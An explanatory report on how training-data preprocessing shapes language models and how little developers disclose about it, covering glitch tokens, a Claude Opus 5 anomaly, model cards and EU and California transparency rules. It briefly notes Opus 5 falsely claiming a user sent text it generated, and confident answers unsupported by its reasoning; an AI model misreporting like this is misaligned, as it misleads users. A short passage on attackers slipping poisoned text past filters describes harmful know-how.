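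In September 2025, Lennart Finke tried to find out which Chinese spam phrases GPT-5 had seen in training. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-5's parameters, so he selected the Chinese tokens whose embeddings in gpt-oss had the largest norms, many of which were advertisements for gambling or pornography. He then asked GPT-5, two smaller versions of it and both gpt-oss models to translate each token and name its language, four times per model.

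He reasoned that a model can't translate a token it has never seen. Of the 49 tokens in his published results, GPT-5 got 18 right all four times and 19 wrong all four times. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, got every token right, so the phrases themselves can be translated.

GPT-5's correct answers are good evidence that it had seen those tokens in training, but its wrong answers give much weaker support to Finke's conclusion that it had not seen the others. Neither gpt-oss model ever correctly translated one token, a lottery advertisement, yet its embedding in gpt-oss has a norm of about 208, compared with about 2 for the reserved tokens, which almost certainly never occurred in training. Training must have changed the advertisement's embedding a great deal, so a model can fail to translate a token that it has seen.

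Finke thought that weight decay had made these norms so small. Readers objected that many developers exempt embeddings from weight decay, in which case the unused tokens would have kept their small starting values. Open models differ in whether they exempt embeddings, so the norms alone don't show which explanation is right. The tokens would be unused under either explanation, but Finke also suggested using their average norm to estimate the number of training steps, which works only if weight decay shrank the norms.

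Finke also noticed that the phrases the models recognized tended to have more search hits on GitHub, where some repositories contain spam and others contain lists of phrases for moderators to block. The rank correlation between search hits and correct answers was 0.448, so the hits account for about a fifth of the variation in the ranks. As Finke acknowledged, phrases with many hits on GitHub may just be common everywhere. A stronger test would also count each phrase in Common Crawl, then check whether GitHub hits still predict recognition among phrases equally common on the web.

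The source of a phrase affects which step to fix. A phrase that advertises a pornographic website could have come from the website itself, from spam on a hacked page or from a moderator's blocklist. A filter that removes pornographic pages would not catch the blocklist.

### Estimating frequency from token numbers

Zhang and colleagues, who labeled the spam tokens in OpenAI's vocabulary, used only the vocabulary to estimate how common such text was. BPE numbers its tokens roughly from the most to the least frequent, so a token's number gives a clue to its frequency. The team built tokenizers from open corpora, counted every token, and fitted the curve

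*F*(*i*) = *e*^*β*₁ × *i*^*β*₂

where *i* is the token's number, *F* is its frequency, and *β*₁ and *β*₂ are fitted constants. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line. Actual tokens scatter around it, so the researchers fitted one line through the middle and two more as lower and upper bounds.

They tested the method on corpora whose frequencies they could count. Bounds fitted to one corpus contained more than 96% of the frequencies in another, except when the second corpus was Dolma, where they contained only 60% to 69%. The method estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text in mC4 was spam or similar material. The true figure was 2.14%, so the estimate was about 46% too high.

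For GPT-4o, they chose token number 185,946, the name of a Japanese pornographic actress. The curve implies that her name makes up 0.000085% of the Chinese text. In web pages that mention her, the published figures imply that the name makes up about 0.017% of the text. Dividing the first share by the second gives the share of such pages:

0.000085% / 0.017% = 0.5%

As a check, the team mixed pages about her into the Pile at 0.5% of the text and built a new vocabulary. Her name became token 181,497, close to its number in OpenAI's vocabulary, while other shares gave clearly different numbers. This match is less convincing than it looks because the Pile is mostly English. If 5% of OpenAI's text were Chinese, 0.5% of the Chinese text would be only 0.025% of the whole, a twentieth of the share in the test.

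Zhang and colleagues also report that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello". But the greeting is token 188,633, so the curve should give the two nearly the same frequency. The team's formula weights tokens by length, which probably accounts for almost all of the difference, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

The name's high position is reasonable evidence that the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary contained many such pages. Even if the 0.5% estimate is accurate, it describes that text and not GPT-4o's training text, because a filter could have removed the pages before the model trained. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check the figure against OpenAI's data.

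### Claude Opus 5 and the unfinished message

In July 2026, users found that a short, unfinished message could make Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 respond to text that nobody had written. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the message as "see the below" followed by a dash. The model often produced a story, a conversation or some other document. When asked where the document came from, the model claimed that the user had sent it.

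Tang and colleagues cite this post in *GlitchPatch* as an example of glitch tokens in a current model. The post suggests instead that the model was continuing an incomplete user message, much as a model does before post-training.

Austin's Nerdy Things, in *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (2026), tested a closely related case. The blog's author had Claude run 649 calls through Amazon's Bedrock service and 720 through Anthropic's own, many of them with a message of just three hyphens. The results give three reasons to doubt that the vocabulary was at fault:

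- Ten hyphens or two number signs had the same effect as three hyphens, but two hyphens did not. The strings that worked all mark headings or breaks in markdown, and they are so common on the web that they are unlikely to be under-trained.
- The model read its input correctly. When a message ended with the line "layout: post", one response began with "_id:", which turned the last word into "post_id:".
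- Context could stop the behavior. Through Anthropic's service, three hyphens alone produced a document in 7 to 10 of 12 calls. When a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) said that the model was chatting with a user, this happened in none of 24 calls. The hyphens were the same in both cases.

An investigator who suspects preprocessing should test several other causes first:

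| Possible cause | Test | Evidence on Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Compare the model before and after post-training | None, because outsiders have only the finished model |
| Chat format | Change the system prompt or the markers around each message | Describing a conversation stopped the behavior |
| Sampling | Repeat the prompt many times, then turn randomness off | Ten identical calls returned between 17 and 4,867 tokens |
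| Serving fault | Try another day and another provider | The behavior occurred through two services |

Sampling means choosing each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so one strange answer is little evidence of how often the model gives it. One reader of the LessWrong post saw the behavior in about 70% of attempts. Another could not reproduce it in more than 30 attempts in the Claude app but succeeded through Anthropic's developer service. Differences in system prompts and in how Anthropic routes requests from each account may explain some of this variation.

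Serving faults are errors in the computers and software that run a finished model, and they can look like data problems. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4's requests in the worst hour. Another was a compiler error that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. A third corrupted the choice of tokens, which could put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Someone who saw those characters might easily have blamed foreign text in the corpus or under-trained tokens. A problem that begins on a particular day without any change to the model and affects only some requests may be a serving fault. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problems as resolved on September 17.

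The most likely explanation for Opus 5's behavior is a combination of chat format and post-training. Pretraining would have taught the model that three hyphens often open a document, and post-training may have included too few examples of people sending a fragment by accident. The blog's tests are evidence against a leak of hidden text from the chat format, because such text could not have continued the user's exact words. But the model could still have misidentified where the user's message ended. Anthropic could test this explanation by adding accidental fragments to the post-training examples, with replies that ask what the user meant, while leaving the tokenizer and pretraining text unchanged.

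## What developers document and who checks it

Tracing a behavior to a preprocessing step would take less guesswork if developers described the steps. Companies usually publish a model card or system card when they release a model, explaining how they built and tested the model. Most of a typical card is about tests of the finished model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has more than 190 pages. In the one sentence about cleaning the training text, the company reports that it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 names the same two methods. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists that model's training data and methods as undisclosed.

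OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is more specific about the tokenizer, which OpenAI has released with a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. It describes the training data as trillions of tokens with a focus on science, technology, coding and general knowledge. Its only detail about filtering is that OpenAI reused the harmful-content filters from GPT-4o.

The table lists what the two companies say about eight preprocessing choices. The entries for Anthropic also draw on the summary of training content that EU law requires. The last column gives examples of specific statements from other projects.

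| Choice | OpenAI, gpt-oss | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Specific statement from another project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode normalization form | Absent | Absent | ELMOD: NFKC, with accents stripped |
| Extraction tool | Absent | Absent | ReScraper: a small language model |
| Language classifier and cutoff | Absent | Absent | FineWeb2: GlotLID, with a formula for each language's cutoff |
| Quality filters | Absent | General terms | Gopher: at least two of eight common words, among other rules |
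| Harmful-content filters | General terms | General terms | *Deep Ignorance*: 6,178 keywords, then a classifier with a threshold of 0.0105 |
| Deduplication method and scope | Absent | General terms | FineWeb: MinHash with 14 buckets of 8, within each snapshot |
| Text used to build the tokenizer | Absent | Absent | StarCoder2: the text itself |
| Check for under-trained tokens | Absent | Absent | MUTANT: a comparison of two tokenizers |

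Neither company describes any of the eight choices in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Even the entry for Anthropic's quality filters relies on a generous reading of "classification", which could also refer to sorting text by language or removing harmful text.

A missing entry doesn't mean the company skipped the step. For example, OpenAI almost certainly removed duplicates before training gpt-oss. Readers can recover a few missing details themselves. OpenAI released the tokenizer, so anyone can give it "x²" and check whether it preserves the exponent, but this test can't detect changes OpenAI made to the text before tokenizing it.

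Fully open projects such as K2-V2, FineWeb2 and OLMo make such checks much easier because outsiders can examine the text itself and find problems that the developers didn't think to describe.

### Describing a choice and testing its effect

An accurate description of a preprocessing step can hide a serious fault. Kumaresan and colleagues' first build collapsed long runs of spaces, which broke most of their Python code, but describing that step accurately would have made it sound like routine cleaning.

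The contents lists of the OpenAI and Anthropic cards include no test of a preprocessing choice. In the closest experiment, OpenAI further trained gpt-oss-120b in biology, chemistry and hacking, as an attacker might. The model did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level. This is useful evidence about the finished model, but it can't show how much the harmful-content filter helped, because OpenAI does not report the same test on a version trained without the filter.

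OpenAI also compared gpt-oss-120b with other developers' open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored close even to the version of gpt-oss-120b that had extra training. This comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect either, because the models weren't built to differ only in filtering.

The "Training data review" section of Anthropic's card covers data from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful attempts, and not the pretraining text. Anthropic used automated tools to summarize about 1.5 million records of Opus 5 practicing tasks during this training. The main concern was that the model sometimes gave confident answers that its own reasoning didn't support.

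The same card reports that internal users of early versions saw occasional "glitchy" passages, often with a temporary switch to another language. The summary of their feedback gives no cause. Foreign-language text in the corpus could produce this behavior, but so could post-training or a serving fault like the one that put Thai characters into Claude's answers in 2025.

No outside evaluator appears to have published a direct test of a preprocessing choice for a leading commercial model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 5's hacking ability and alignment, but its tests used an already trained model. A direct test would require the developer's corpus and two training runs that differ only in the preprocessing choice.

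Developers sometimes test preprocessing choices in separate research, as Chen and colleagues did at Anthropic with a filter for information about weapons. Anthropic doesn't say in the Opus 5 card's paragraph on training data whether it used that filter for Opus 5, so readers can't tell whether the results are relevant to the model they are using.

### What the EU asks about preprocessing

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the template. The summaries are mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their legal rights. The Commission also hopes they will help researchers evaluate a model's limitations and help companies that build on the model judge how diverse its data is.

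Both of those last two aims depend partly on preprocessing, but the template asks little about it:

| Subject | What the developer must provide | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion | How much each step removed |
| Languages | A description of the languages covered | The classifier and cutoff |
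| Large public datasets | Their names and, if the developer used only part of one, the general approach to selecting it | Filter settings |
| Websites the developer crawled | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies | The extraction tool |
| Illegal content | A general description of how the developer avoided or removed it | Details that would reveal trade secrets |

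The ranges for the amount of text are too broad to reveal much. A corpus of 2 billion tokens would fall in the same range as one of 9 trillion. The ranges also refer to the text left after preprocessing, so they don't show how much text the pipeline started with.

The template's section on data processing covers only illegal content and website owners' requests to keep their text out of training. It excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model", which include most quality filters. According to the notice, the Commission excluded these practices to keep "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" confidential.

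The request about large public datasets comes closest to covering quality filters. A developer that kept a tenth of Common Crawl used only part of it, so a regulator could reasonably expect a sentence on how the developer chose that part. But the notice doesn't specify whether ordinary filtering counts as selecting part of a dataset.

The template has no questions about normalization, extraction or deduplication. It mentions tokenization only as an optional detail to explain how a developer measured the amount of text. Developers also don't have to list AI models they used only to clean or enrich data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that any further information is voluntary.

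The Act also requires developers to keep more detailed technical documentation, which the public doesn't see, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must cover how they curated their data, for example by cleaning and filtering it. The AI Office could therefore learn about preprocessing choices that outside researchers can't examine. Most developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement, though they still have to publish the summary.

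### The summaries so far

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows that a developer can complete the template while disclosing little about its data. The summary reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names Common Crawl as a source, but doesn't describe how the company selected pages from it. In the field for a list of domain names, it describes types of site, such as technical documentation and reference works. It names seven languages as examples, including Breton and Basque, but doesn't give the amount of text in each.

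In the summary's one sentence on illegal content, Anthropic says it takes measures "such as active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". The last field is an optional one for other information about data processing, and Anthropic entered "Not applicable". But according to the system card, the company deduplicated its data, which would have been relevant there.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries in an exhaustive search that ended in January 2026. None came from the major developers, although many of them had released new models. The study introduced a method for grading the summaries, which the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin now uses in its public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. The tracker lists 80 summaries, 64 of which have been graded.

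| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | A | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Hy3 | Tencent | C+ | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The highest grades went mostly to smaller projects, including several that publish much of their data. The largest American and Chinese companies are in the middle or near the bottom. But the grades are a poor guide to how well a developer documents preprocessing. Blankvoort and colleagues score each summary on 242 points, and only 17 of them concern the section on data processing. That section covers only illegal content and opt-outs, so a summary could earn the top grade without mentioning deduplication.

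The tracker also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the researchers could find none. The researchers call this list preliminary. It includes gpt-oss, which OpenAI released on August 5, 2025, three days after the requirement took effect. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before that date.

The AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen,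 didn't say which companies had received them.

The AI Accountability Lab says that the office is also investigating whether developers have followed the rules on summaries. Stricter enforcement could produce fuller lists of websites and more of the missing summaries, but it is unlikely to reveal much about quality filters or deduplication, because a developer can fill in the template correctly without describing either.

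### California's law and the transparency index

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, addresses preprocessing more directly. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose. This covers every step in a pipeline, including those the EU template omits. But developers don't have to disclose the settings they used, so one might answer with a sentence about removing duplicates and low-quality text to improve performance.

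Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that neither law will make companies accountable while the practices, standards and reasons behind their systems stay hidden. The evidence on preprocessing supports this, since two developers could both list Common Crawl even if one kept most of the text in a dialect and the other kept almost none.

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compiled by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, is voluntary and covers more information. Its 2025 edition scores developers on 100 indicators, three of which cover the methods, purposes and techniques of data processing. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though part of the drop may be due to new indicators and the addition of companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. A developer can satisfy the three data-processing indicators by describing its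 methods, so a perfect score would not show that anyone had tested how those methods affect a model's behavior.

### Why developers say so little

Companies often argue that their data pipelines are trade secrets, and the European Commission accepted that argument when it designed its template. The argument is strongest for quality classifiers, since a better one can save a company a lot of money.

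The case for secrecy is much weaker for the normalization form, because outsiders can often detect it from a published tokenizer. Reflection described its pipeline in detail even though it competes with other developers. A developer could also report a filter's effects without revealing how the filter works, for example by publishing the share of text it removed in each language.

Developers probably also disclose little because they fear lawsuits, though they have little incentive to say so. The EU summary exists partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so a detailed one could help someone sue the developer. The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that this risk is real. But the main legal risk comes from revealing which works a company used, and naming a language classifier or a cutoff reveals almost nothing about that.

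A third concern is that published details could help attackers. Someone who wanted to plant text in a future training corpus could use a filter's keywords and threshold to find wording that passes, and use the deduplication settings to vary each copy just enough that none are removed. These are good reasons not to publish every setting of a filter still in use, but they don't apply to most extraction or normalization choices.

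The concern is also less serious after training. O'Brien and colleagues described their biology filter in detail, but knowing how it worked would not give an attacker the text it removed.

Anthropic mentioned two of these reasons when it asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to check a draft of the Opus 5 card's alignment section against internal discussions. It told the reviewer that it wanted to be as transparent as possible without disclosing competitively sensitive information, drawing attention to ways of misusing the model, or publishing claims it couldn't support. Mythos 5 found the draft honest but identified two main omissions, and Anthropic revised the section. A similar review could compare a card's description of preprocessing with the pipeline's actual settings, although a model made by the same company is not an independent auditor.

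Confidential access could meet many of the objections, because an evaluator or regulator could examine the pipeline and publish conclusions without revealing the settings. The EU's technical documentation already works partly this way. But other researchers couldn't check the conclusions, and a written description still wouldn't show how the choices affected the model.

### What happened after outsiders reported faults

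Some developers have acted on specific reports. The Gemma team did so with its HTML tokens, and the maintainers of the Wikipedia parser did so with its flag emoji, after hearing from Land and Bartolo. In both cases, the researchers could identify the exact fault, and the maintainers could fix it by changing software.

Correcting the parser prevents new errors but doesn't repair models already trained on the faulty text. The vocabulary of Cohere's Command R, for example, still contains fragments of flag emoji. To remove them, Cohere would have to change the vocabulary and at least partly retrain the model.

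Faults in a widely used vocabulary are harder to correct. According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI extended the o200k vocabulary with tokens for its chat format. The card's description of the tokenizer doesn't mention the phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography advertisements in o200k. OpenAI may have kept the vocabulary because doing so let it reuse its existing software and processed data.

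Tang and colleagues reported glitch tokens to nine developers, who couldn't solve the problem with one shared patch because each model needs its own list of replacements.

Mätzler writes that the EU's AI Office has opened new channels for reporting faults, including a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. The whistleblower tool may matter most for preprocessing, since employees can see the pipeline and outsiders usually can't. The office might still lack the power to pursue a report of a damaged corpus unless the damage also broke one of the Act's rules.
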